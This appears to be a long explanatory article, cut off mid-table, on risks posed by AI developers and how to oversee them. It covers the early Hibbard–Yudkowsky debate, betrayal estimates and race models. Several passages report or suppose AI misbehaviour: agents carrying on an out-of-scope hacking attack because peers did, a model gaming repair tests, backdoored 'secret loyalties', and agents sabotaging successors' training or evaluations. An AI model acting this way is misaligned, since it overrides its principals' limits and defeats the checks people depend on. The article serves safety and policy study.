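# Risks posed by the developers of advanced AI, and how to oversee the teams that build it

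## Why the people who build advanced AI are counted as a risk

The people who build advanced artificial intelligence can do serious harm through error, haste or intent. Writers on AI safety discuss this danger alongside the better-known risk that an AI system might escape its makers' control. People on AI mailing lists were already arguing about the risk from developers in the early 2000s, and by 2026 heads of AI companies were raising it too. In an essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves," ranking them just after authoritarian governments. AI companies own large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whose opinions they could try to influence.

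### The systems and their makers

Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody has settled the exact threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term "frustratingly nebulous" and proposes the abilities of a well-educated adult as the threshold, with a score from 0% to 100% based on the cognitive tests psychologists give people.

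Oversight need not wait for agreement on the bar, because AI already does much of the work inside the companies that make it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, states that as of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 90% of the code the company merged into its codebase. At OpenAI, research staff used 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. Humans still set the higher-level direction and decide what to release, but the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

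A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time, and there are very few of them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five with the most computing power. It also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers, though they compete with less computing power. California's SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA, 2025, an archive of AI legislation) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

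Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and no developer can yet do this reliably. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a failure outside the laboratory. In a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, AI agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task but carried on. One agent produced the reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

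An insider is anyone whose position gives them access to a project's models, code or decisions. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers employees, contractors, vendors and repair staff, as well as people who know an organisation's plans. Chief executives are clearly insiders too, but security departments work for them and seldom have the standing to treat them as suspects.

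### Two agency problems

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you (the agent) to serve your interests when you (the principal) cannot see all they do. The philosopher John Danaher gave an example in a 2014 post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. A buyer has no time to view houses and hires an agent to find one and negotiate the price. The agent wants the fee and will never live in the house, and the buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent visited or how hard the agent bargained.

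A principal-agent problem arises only when the two parties have different interests and the agent knows things the principal does not. A commenter under *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explained that a principal who could monitor perfectly would write a contract that punished every lapse, leaving the agent no room to shirk. Since nobody monitors perfectly, principals also try to align the agent's interests with their own. Shareholders, who own a company but do not run it, often pay managers in stock so that both gain from the same things. This remedy works poorly for AI because stock aligns a laboratory's executives with its investors but not with people outside the company, who would bear most of the harm from an accident.

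In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a project to build a highly capable AI involves two principal-agent problems. The project's sponsor, who might be a single rich backer, a government or humanity as a whole, has to worry whether the scientists and programmers will act in the sponsor's interest. The project has to worry whether the AI will act in the project's interest. Bostrom thought the first problem was ordinary and listed ordinary remedies, such as background checks on key staff, software that records every change to the code, and several independent monitors. He called the second the control problem and thought it would need new techniques, because a system capable of planning could behave well under observation until it no longer had to. Most of *Superintelligence* is about the control problem, as is much of the technical literature since. *Relative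 Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise treats a badly specified AI objective as a case of an agent departing from its principal's interests.

A political scientist made an early complaint about that emphasis in *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter. The commenter objected that many participants wrote as "we" and assumed that all AI designers would behave in similar, benign ways. The commenter pointed out that states, companies and rival agencies within one government have different aims, and that some will be more careful than others.

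Solving the control problem completely would not answer this complaint, because the system would then do whatever the people in charge of it intend. The sponsor would get what it wants if those people wanted the same thing, but if they wanted to spy on rivals or tilt an election, the system would do that instead. Such a system may also remove an old safeguard. A scheme that needs two hundred employees can fail because one of them refuses or calls a journalist, and a perfectly obedient system will do neither. Großmann asks "aligned to what?" and lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as rival answers, but an overseer also has to ask whose instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values they are.

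One response to this risk is to build a system that refuses some orders, including its maker's, and Anthropic has tried this. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine human oversight but add that this "does not mean blind obedience, including towards Anthropic". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, singles out a passage that tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request. A model that really had this disposition would be a check on its own developer. But Anthropic writes the document, does the training and can revise both. The constitution covers the general-access models, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. The refusal offers some protection against a rogue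 employee or a customer, but against the company's leadership it holds only as long as the leadership leaves it in place, or as long as someone else can verify that they have.

The problems of overseeing developers and controlling the AI they build also increasingly overlap. Bostrom could treat human developers and their product separately, but AI agents now do a good part of the developing. Pistillo and colleagues regard a misaligned agent doing this work as an insider who could tamper with the training of its successors or sabotage the tests meant to catch it. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. A sponsor who trusts every engineer therefore still has reason to ask what the engineers know about the work.

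### Four kinds of developer risk

It helps to sort the ways a team can do harm by what its members know and by whether its leaders would want an overseer to find out. The examples below are invented.

In honest error, nobody intends harm or sees it coming. For example, a company trains a model to repair security holes and rewards it whenever a repair passes an automatic test. The model learns to pass the test without closing the hole, its scores climb, and the company sells the repairs to hospitals. The team's leaders would welcome an outsider who spotted the fault. They may no longer understand the work well enough to spot it themselves. Pistillo and colleagues quote a passage in which frontier developers already report that teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand".

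Teams that rush because of competition, by contrast, know what they are skipping. For example, a safety lead might ask for six more weeks of testing on the day a rival announces a launch, and the chief executive might allow six days, with everyone in the room understanding which tests will be dropped. The pressure to do this rises as AI takes over more of the research. A process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so once machines do most of the work, human review becomes the bottleneck, and each check that a company drops speeds it up more than the last one did. Conscience does little to prevent this. Anthropic considers AI potentially dangerous but describes its decision to develop it as "a calculated bet", because powerful AI may be coming regardless and it is better to have careful developers at the frontier. This reasoning may be right, but every company that thinks it is more careful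 than its rivals can use it to justify staying in the race.

The third kind is deliberate use for private ends. For example, a chief executive might have two trusted engineers add material to a model's training so that it steers government offices asking for advice towards suppliers the executive owns. The model would then have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its stated purpose. People who direct a powerful AI face a moral hazard, the temptation to use it for themselves, and at the extreme they could use it to seize political power. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of such hidden tampering, says that when capabilities jump suddenly, executives "may face unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert their own systems. The overseer then has to investigate the company's leaders, who control most of the records.

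Some AI scientists doubt that any developer could get far with this. Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist about AI risk, holds that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for one actor to keep a decisive advantage, according to a reconstruction of his argument from a podcast interview in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). Some figures from Epoch AI support him. *Leading AI companies* reports that the best downloadable model matches the cyber skills that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used probably less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though it expects their share to grow. However, frontier companies themselves expect that an early advantage could compound into a durable lead once models help build their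 successors. LeCun's argument, if it holds, is a good reason to think that lasting domination by one company is unlikely. It is less reassuring about what someone could do with a six-month lead, and it doesn't address the risk from the supplier-steering executive, who needs no lead.

The last risk is theft or sabotage by an individual insider. For example, a contractor who maintains storage servers and is angry over a cancelled contract might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and sell them to a foreign intelligence service. The developer's leadership is the victim in such cases and will usually cooperate with an overseer, but its defences may still be inadequate. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says leading developers have conceded that they cannot yet stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state. *AI Integrity*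 rates insiders as moderately likely to tamper with a model and foreign states as the most likely. These ratings are judgements based on motive and means rather than a count of cases, and the two categories overlap when a state recruits an employee.

Real cases will mix these kinds of risk. For example, a company in a hurry might give too many people access to its model's weights, and one of those people might steal the weights.

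### Who might check a team

Eight parties are in a position to restrain a development team.

| Party | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Code, data, internal messages, the mood of a meeting | Object, refuse, report, resign |
| Executives | Nearly anything they ask for | Halt a training run or a release, dismiss staff |
| Board | Mostly what executives bring to it | Replace the chief executive, set conditions |
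| Investors | Accounts, forecasts, private briefings | Withhold money, vote any shares that carry votes |
| Customers | The model's behaviour in their own use | Complain, switch supplier, sue |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties to a case produce | Order disclosure, award damages, forbid conduct |
| Governments | What developers must file and what staff report | Investigate, fine, legislate, stop a project where the law allows |
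| The public | Published documents, the press, the released product | Vote, protest, stop buying |

The people who can see the most of an advanced AI project work for the project they would have to restrain. Senior personnel such as chief executives, chief scientists and internal safety committees decide whether to deploy a model or begin a costly training run. Pistillo and colleagues describe policymakers as "flying blind" on how much of the work AI has taken over. Customers and the public see a model only after its release, which is late if the harm comes from a system the company uses internally.

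California's law narrows the gap somewhat. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and gives all frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But the developer writes the summary, and officials reading either kind of filing learn only what the company found and chose to include. Both kinds are exempt from public-records requests, and people outside the state government will get an annual report with anonymised totals.

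Oversight has to start with deciding what to guard against, because measures that suit an honest team in a hurry will not catch a dishonest one. Next, it must be clear who commands the project and who can remove them; otherwise nobody knows on whose behalf the staff are being watched. The project can then screen insiders and divide their powers so that no one person can do great damage alone. After that, the model itself needs to be examined, since a team that passes every check may still have built something with a hidden purpose. People outside the project need to receive the findings, and some of them need the power to stop the project.

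## The early debate over trusting AI developers

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on two AI mailing lists about whether the public could trust the people who would build advanced AI. Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote visualisation software and had published a book on superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both men expected a "singularity", a period in which machine intelligence would quickly rise to very high levels. Both also thought a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, but they disagreed about why anyone would build one.

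### The exchange of May 2003

Yudkowsky's institute had set out its approach in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a nearly book-length text on building an AI that would stay benevolent while rewriting its own code. The text also argued against regulation, on the grounds that Congress would probably pass unworkable rules and that rules were unnecessary because "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who would be most able to make AI safe.

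Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error. He argued that researchers might have the ideas, but wealthy organisations would own the machines. He contrasted the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks with the $5 billion computers that would run the most powerful AI. The ideas would reach those organisations because researchers publish their work, take jobs or sell what they find, and a government could also seize their work. A corporation that owned the AI would then choose to make it value profit, and a government would choose political and military power. Hibbard expected the dangerous systems to be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He thought only a strong public movement could protect everyone else, by pushing elected governments to create an agency that monitored AI development and enforced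 rules, much as governments already regulate cars and household chemicals.

He also found a loophole in the institute's own guidelines, which used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" but left their definitions to the programmers or the AI. A company could therefore follow the guidelines exactly while defining those words to suit itself.

The next day, Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He argued that a builder who wants to give an AI any chosen values must understand moral failure and moral improvement well enough to put that understanding into a machine. He thought anyone who could do this could also give the AI values that represented the whole species, and he found it hard to believe that anyone able to learn this would use it for something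 "so small and mean" as profit or power. He thought builders without the understanding would not get what they asked for, and their AI would probably kill them and everyone else. He described people who fought over an AI's values as "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

If Yudkowsky was right, a selfish builder could hardly ever succeed, because anyone competent enough to succeed would not be selfish. Plenty of later work supports his engineering judgement that incompetent builders would fail, but he offered little evidence for his judgement about the character of competent ones. He appealed to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He wrote that anyone who understood the game deeply could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. But understanding the game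 does not remove the gain from betrayal, and a person who can win outright may have no need to cooperate.

Yudkowsky also said that Hibbard's politics rested on a different picture of AI. He attributed six assumptions to Hibbard and rejected all of them:

- AI systems are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology.
- An AI's power depends on the computing resources behind it, and everyone has access to much the same kind of AI.
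- No single system improves itself rapidly and leaves the others behind. Everyone's AI gets better at roughly the same rate.
- Giving an AI whatever morality you choose is easy and reliable.
- Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
- A design contains settings that officials can understand and over which society and the developers have conflicting interests, and this conflict matters more than how competent the developers are.

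Yudkowsky conceded that he might "write it off as ordinary politics" if an AI project did fit this description. He was concerned about a system that could improve itself fast enough to escape everyone's control.

Hibbard shared only some of these views. In a message of 16 May on the same thread, Hibbard (2003) said that people could control an AI's basic values and the accuracy of its picture of the world, but not its detailed thoughts. He named "powerful people and institutions" as the main danger. He also wanted the people who taught young AI systems to undergo public monitoring and the kind of screening governments use for people who control major weapons.

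Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the list, suggested that the two sides really disagreed about whether one system would improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond (a "hard takeoff") or AI would improve gradually, so that governments could react (a "soft takeoff"). Hibbard (2003), replying on 26 May, expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He saw three possible policies: prohibit AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible, and that without regulation the probability of unsafe AI was close to 1.

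In the same message, Hibbard addressed objections that people still raise. Some list members said officials would be too stupid to understand the designs. Hibbard pointed out that the Manhattan Project had employed very clever people and that designers would have to prove their systems safe, so inspectors would not need to work everything out. Others feared that rules would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections, which would slow them down too. He expected whistleblowers to expose most secret projects in an open society. He had no good answer to the possibility that some countries would not regulate, and called it "a disturbing problem".

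### Hibbard's draft regulation

Yudkowsky challenged people who wanted regulation to name one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the odds of a good outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said no one had met the challenge so far. On 29 May, Hibbard (2003) produced a draft, but admitted he had no practical experience of regulation, law or security.

The draft applied to any artifact that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Hibbard put N at about 10^15, which he hoped was low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Human happiness had to be the machine's only initial reinforcement value, meaning the quantity a learning system tries to increase. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its readings would serve as the reward. The draft would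 not cover most weather models, because they do not learn. Other harmless uses could get exemptions after an inspection, and courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

He offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the threshold, and it would have several competing designs and enough money to draw talented people away from outlaw projects. Every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would contain a mechanism that detected when many such chips were working together on one problem and shut them down unless they had an inspection certificate. Police would cultivate informers, since ambitious projects need many people, who take bribes and fall out with each other. Treaties would extend the rules abroad, with a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

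The looser version also let private projects operate under licence. Inspectors would sit in their design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that each design complied. Legislators have since revived the idea of putting inspectors in design teams. In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews.

Hibbard listed events that could make the plan fail. A new technology might let anyone with $100 million build a machine capable of 10^30 operations per second, or a project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

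The draft met Yudkowsky's challenge in form, because it had a threshold, a test and a means of enforcement, but the threshold is now outdated. A single data-centre chip of the mid-2020s can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so the rule would now cover individual servers. A machine running at that speed would need about 3,200 years to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. The idea of using computing power to decide whom to regulate survived, but any specific threshold needs regular revision.

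The reward was a worse problem. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied the next year that this assumed a superintelligence would be worse than an ordinary person at telling a human from a drawing. But a system could know that a drawing is not a person and still produce drawings, if drawings raised the score it was built to raise. Inspectors who faithfully enforced Hibbard's rule could therefore have required every developer to build the same flaw into its AI.

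### Coherent Extrapolated Volition as a rule for programmers

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, said what his own team should do with a superintelligence if the team ever learned to control one. The AI would work out what humanity would want under better conditions, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and act where those wishes agreed. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, and Fred would choose that box if he knew. The AI would make this kind of prediction for everybody alive. It would need strong agreement to steer people towards a particular future, but much less to prevent something. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would have to stop visibly and safely.

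The proposal also served as a code of conduct for programmers. Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks" who did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He illustrated what this ruled out with a fictional character, Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky said he would delete an adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. Dennis could then not recommend himself, and would have to propose a general policy that he could live with if someone else were in charge.

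Yudkowsky also argued that programmers had to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the initial design. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to control a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong, asked what advice he would give them, and resolved to follow it himself. Telling either side to write in the other's values would be useless, but each could ask the other to include the whole world. Neither would then have much to gain by attacking the other's project.

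Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the team could stop the process once it was running but could not adjust it to get a result they preferred. The team might also appoint a tolerant, broad-minded "Last Judge," who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. Yudkowsky was unsure whether a judge was a good idea, because people today might be horrified by a future better than their own and veto it, as an American of 1800 might have vetoed the America of 2000.

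If the judge said no, Yudkowsky thought the programmers could reasonably try up to three designs, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. This is the base-2 logarithm of three, or roughly the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to pick one of three options. Trying sixteen designs would give them four bits. This is a neat way to measure how much choosing a team has done, but it doesn't account for how different the choices are, since a single bit would be enough to choose between freedom and dictatorship.

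Yudkowsky admitted that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He accepted that 80% of people might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he refused to add a bill of rights to prevent it. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

The scheme had a large gap as a check on developers. Yudkowsky asked whether well-meaning projects would have anything to fight over, but he assumed that someone had already filtered out every project whose leaders simply wanted to take over the world. Hibbard wanted a regulator to do that filtering. Someone also had to verify that a team had followed the rules, because a team that secretly favoured itself could still claim to have included everyone, and could choose what its Last Judge saw.

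In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard welcomed the removal of the undefined words but complained that Yudkowsky was still telling people to ignore politics. He doubted that a small nonprofit could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, received that treatment.

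Hibbard also thought the extrapolation would probably fail, because predicting people's future wishes gives a range of possible futures, and there may be no single wish that fits them all. Yudkowsky's rules would then require the team to shut down its system, but Hibbard asked how this would prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence by other means. The same objection applies to most schemes of voluntary restraint, since less scrupulous teams can continue after the most scrupulous team stops.

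### A guess at the odds of betrayal

Hibbard was mainly suspicious of corporations and governments. In early 2013, Elithrion, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, asked in *The Need for Human Friendliness* whether Yudkowsky's own team at MIRI could be trusted. In the essay's scenario, MIRI builds a provably friendly AI before anyone can build an unfriendly one. A year and a half later, Yudkowsky is "god-emperor" of everything humanity can reach, and the other senior researchers are his ministers. Elithrion put the probability of something like this at around 15% if MIRI succeeded in this way.

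The estimate combined four claims. Nobody can see what goes on in another person's head, many or most people are selfish, looking altruistic attracts more support than announcing a plan to rule the world, and people can act well enough to keep up the pretence, as spies do. Elithrion gave these probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, and multiplied them:

1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

The result applied if the person was determined enough. Elithrion admitted in a footnote to having probably picked the numbers largely to justify the 15%.

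Multiplying the probabilities is valid if the claims are independent, or if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier claims are true. Elithrion called the claims "reasonably independent". The claim about other people's minds is certain, so it is independent of the other three. Those three affect one another, since selfish people have more reason to practise acting, and people who are bad at acting seldom end up running charities.

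Suppose 100 people could lead the project. On Elithrion's figures, 50 of them are altruists and 20 are selfish people who pose convincingly as altruists. The other 30 are selfish people who don't pose or do it badly, and a careful board would turn them down. That leaves 70 candidates who look altruistic, 20 of whom are frauds, so the board's risk of choosing a fraud is 29%, not 20%.

The answer also moves a long way with the inputs. The alternatives below are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of them.

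| Assumption | Selfish | Gains by posing | Can keep up the act | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elithrion's figures | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Low pay and an odd cause put selfish people off | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Leaders rise because they are persuasive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% |
| Low on every count | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1% |
| High on every count | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65% |

Ordinary selfishness is also very different from wanting to rule the world. If only one in ten successful frauds would seize power, the 29% falls to about 3%. But the calculation leaves out people who start out honest and change once they have power. The 15% is not a sound basis for a decision. The four claims are more useful, because an overseer can ask which of them a given safeguard would change.

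Elithrion didn't think the matter was urgent, because a selfish builder would need to do nearly the same technical work as an altruistic one to avoid killing everyone, and because a god-emperor would probably be better than an unfriendly AI. Elithrion still suggested three remedies for the longer term.

The most drastic proposal was extreme transparency, with microphones and cameras following all the main researchers and a hundred volunteers reviewing every minute of the recordings each day. This is feasible for a tiny team. Five researchers recorded for 16 hours a day produce 80 hours of material, or 48 minutes per volunteer. A company with 1,000 staff would produce 16,000 hours and need 2,000 people watching in eight-hour shifts, not counting anyone reviewing the work of its AI agents. One commenter warned that so much openness would make a government more likely to treat the project as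 a weapon and step in. Another joked that the volunteers would become "the hundred Grand Moffs", after the imperial governors in Star Wars. The commenter Elithrion doubted that a conspiracy of that size could avoid leaks.

Good lie detection would be a direct way to expose people who were only pretending to hold certain goals. Elithrion thought existing technology was inadequate but might improve by the time anyone needed it. Even then, someone who had pretended for decades might answer questions in character without showing any sign of lying. A commenter replied that after so long the pretended goals might well have become the real ones. Elithrion thought a careful person could prevent this by treating every sacrifice along the way as serving the original aim.

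Elithrion was least sure about the third remedy, organisational design, but suggested a very large team whose members checked each other's work. How much this helps depends on how many people it takes to redirect the AI. Suppose each of five key people has an independent 15% chance of being a fraud. If any one of them can redirect the AI alone, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.85^5, or 56%, and adding people raises it. If all five have to take part, the chance that they are all frauds is 0.15^5, or about 1 in 13,000. The real chance would be higher, because a dishonest leader would recruit dishonest colleagues, but requiring several people to act together still matters far more than having a large staff. Elithrion rejected the simpler plan of letting the team write all the code and checking it afterwards, since skilled programmers could hide things in it or change it at the last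 moment.

A commenter proposed that rival teams each build their own AI and inspect the others', with nobody switching anything on until all the teams agreed. The new systems would then compare goals and shut down if those goals conflicted. The commenter acknowledged that the weaker teams might trust the strongest one, that small differences in goals might trigger a shutdown every time, and that the delay would give outsiders time to launch something worse.

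### Requiring two consents

By 2016 Yudkowsky himself was treating the temptations of power as a problem for AI projects. *Moral hazards in AGI development* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a note for the online AI alignment reference Arbital, discussed the moral hazard facing the directors of an advanced AGI, who might declare themselves God-Emperors. Yudkowsky saw this as one reason to want an AI that eventually took its direction from something like Coherent Extrapolated Volition, because programmers would then hold power for a shorter time. But he thought such a system was far too difficult to build safely on the first attempt. He thought the first AGI would have to carry out limited tasks on human orders, which would expose the people giving those orders to the temptation.

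Yudkowsky warned anyone who recommended oversight to "think hard about moral hazard in the overseers". If overseers can command the AI by themselves, the temptation only moves to other people, who may be less trustworthy than the programmers. He proposed that programmers and overseers both have to agree to a task before the AI carries it out.

To illustrate the benefit with invented numbers, suppose the programmers and the overseers each have an independent 15% chance of being willing to misuse the AI. If either group can act alone, the chance that at least one would is 28%. If both have to agree, the chance of misuse is 2.25%, though it rises towards 15% if the programmers choose their own overseers, because the two groups' characters are then no longer independent. Requiring agreement also blocks some good tasks. If each group wrongly and independently refuses one in ten, 19% never happen.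 And if both groups must consent to start something, either should be able to stop it, which fits Yudkowsky's earlier distinction between steering wheels and off switches.

Yudkowsky insisted that the overseers and the programmers must need each other's agreement in practice, not just on paper. If the overseers could redevelop the technology in a month so that it obeyed only them, the programmers' refusal would delay them by only a month. The same applies to a government that can seize a model's weights, or to engineers who keep a private copy. An overseer therefore has to know where every copy is and who could run one. This rule came before the broader criteria for a trustworthy project that Yudkowsky drew up in 2017, but it already went well beyond his position of 2003. At that time he had expected people able to control an AI to be above the temptation to abuse that control.

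### Open-source development

Another way to avoid trusting one team is to let everyone see its work. A commenter under Elithrion's post argued that if Yudkowsky proved theorems about friendly AI before he had an AI to apply them to, publishing them would be in everyone's interest, because other projects could build safely and many people would check the mathematics. The commenter added that if he had both the theorems and a finished AI, outsiders could do nothing about it.

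The case for publishing is strong for safety methods and weaker for the AI itself. Yudkowsky argued in 2003 and 2004 that growing computing power was dangerous because it let people build AI with less and less understanding. Publishing a working design would do the same. Even an outside inspection carries some of this risk, and another commenter pointed out that inspectors would have to be trusted not to use what they learned to start a competing project. Hibbard's critique contained a different reason for doubt, that research in the public domain would still end up serving wealthy organisations because they owned the largest computers.

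Releasing the weights of a trained model reduces the developer's power because others can run the model without its permission. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by some months, according to the Epoch AI figures on cyber skills, so releases have limited how long any lead lasts without removing it. A company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a fault, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A release also shows outsiders only what the developer chose to publish, not whether it runs the same model internally.

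### How the predictions held up

Hibbard was right about who would build advanced AI. A handful of wealthy organisations lead the field, using machines that cost far more than a researcher could afford. He also predicted that AI would have close personal relations with huge numbers of people, which was remarkable for 2003. Amodei recently gave a very similar warning, that AI companies could try to influence their users' opinions. Hibbard was less accurate about the values those organisations would choose. They have commercial motives, but at least one has also trained its models on a published document with instructions to refuse some of the organisation's orders.

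His political forecasts were mixed. He expected serious demand for regulation only when machines began to show real intelligence, which he thought was decades away, and legislators waited about two decades. But he also thought unregulated AI was politically impossible, and companies built very capable systems under few binding rules. SB 53 makes large developers report on risks but lets them choose their models' values, which is much less regulation than he wanted. No government has yet taken over a leading American developer in the way he predicted. He was also wrong that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses until it connected the word with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. Language models learned to do a great deal of reasoning from text.

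Yudkowsky was right that error would be a central danger and that inspectors could not simply judge an AI's morality by examining its design, which developers still struggle to do with their own models. He was also right that people with little understanding "may be able to brute-force AI given truly insane amounts of computing power", since developers did scale up systems whose inner workings they understand poorly. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* complains that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, mocked the neural-network approach that succeeded, and repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. The complaint seems fair about the route he thought most likely, though his 2003 message shows that he also saw brute force as a possibility.

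That other route undermines his argument that selfish, "small and mean" people would lack the understanding needed to build anything more capable than a "thermostat AI". Once builders could rely largely on money and computing power, they no longer needed a deep understanding of morality, and any protection that requirement might have given disappeared. He also argued that even if such people succeeded, they would lose control of what they built. That may prove true of much stronger systems, but current ones follow their owners' wishes well enough to be worth misusing.

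The disagreement about speed remains unresolved. So far AI has improved over years, with several companies at similar levels, which is closer to Hibbard's soft takeoff. But models now do a growing share of the research on their successors, as Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to do. Hibbard's inspectors could follow a design team that worked at human speed. If machines do most of the design work, inspectors may be able to keep up only if they can pause the project.

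## Guarding against error and haste

Many specialists rank the haste that competition causes among the worst dangers in AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and showed them each other's reasons. The experts rated competition between developers joint most severe, alongside dangerous AI capabilities. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. This figure only summarises opinion. The same experts thought practical countermeasures would reduce the chance to 10% or less.

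### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

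A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are closely matched, and one can overtake the others by dropping a few precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival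 is worth se, because the team gets s instead of s(1 − e), so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team also runs an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

The other two cases follow from similar reasoning:

| What teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
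| Only their own, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n) |
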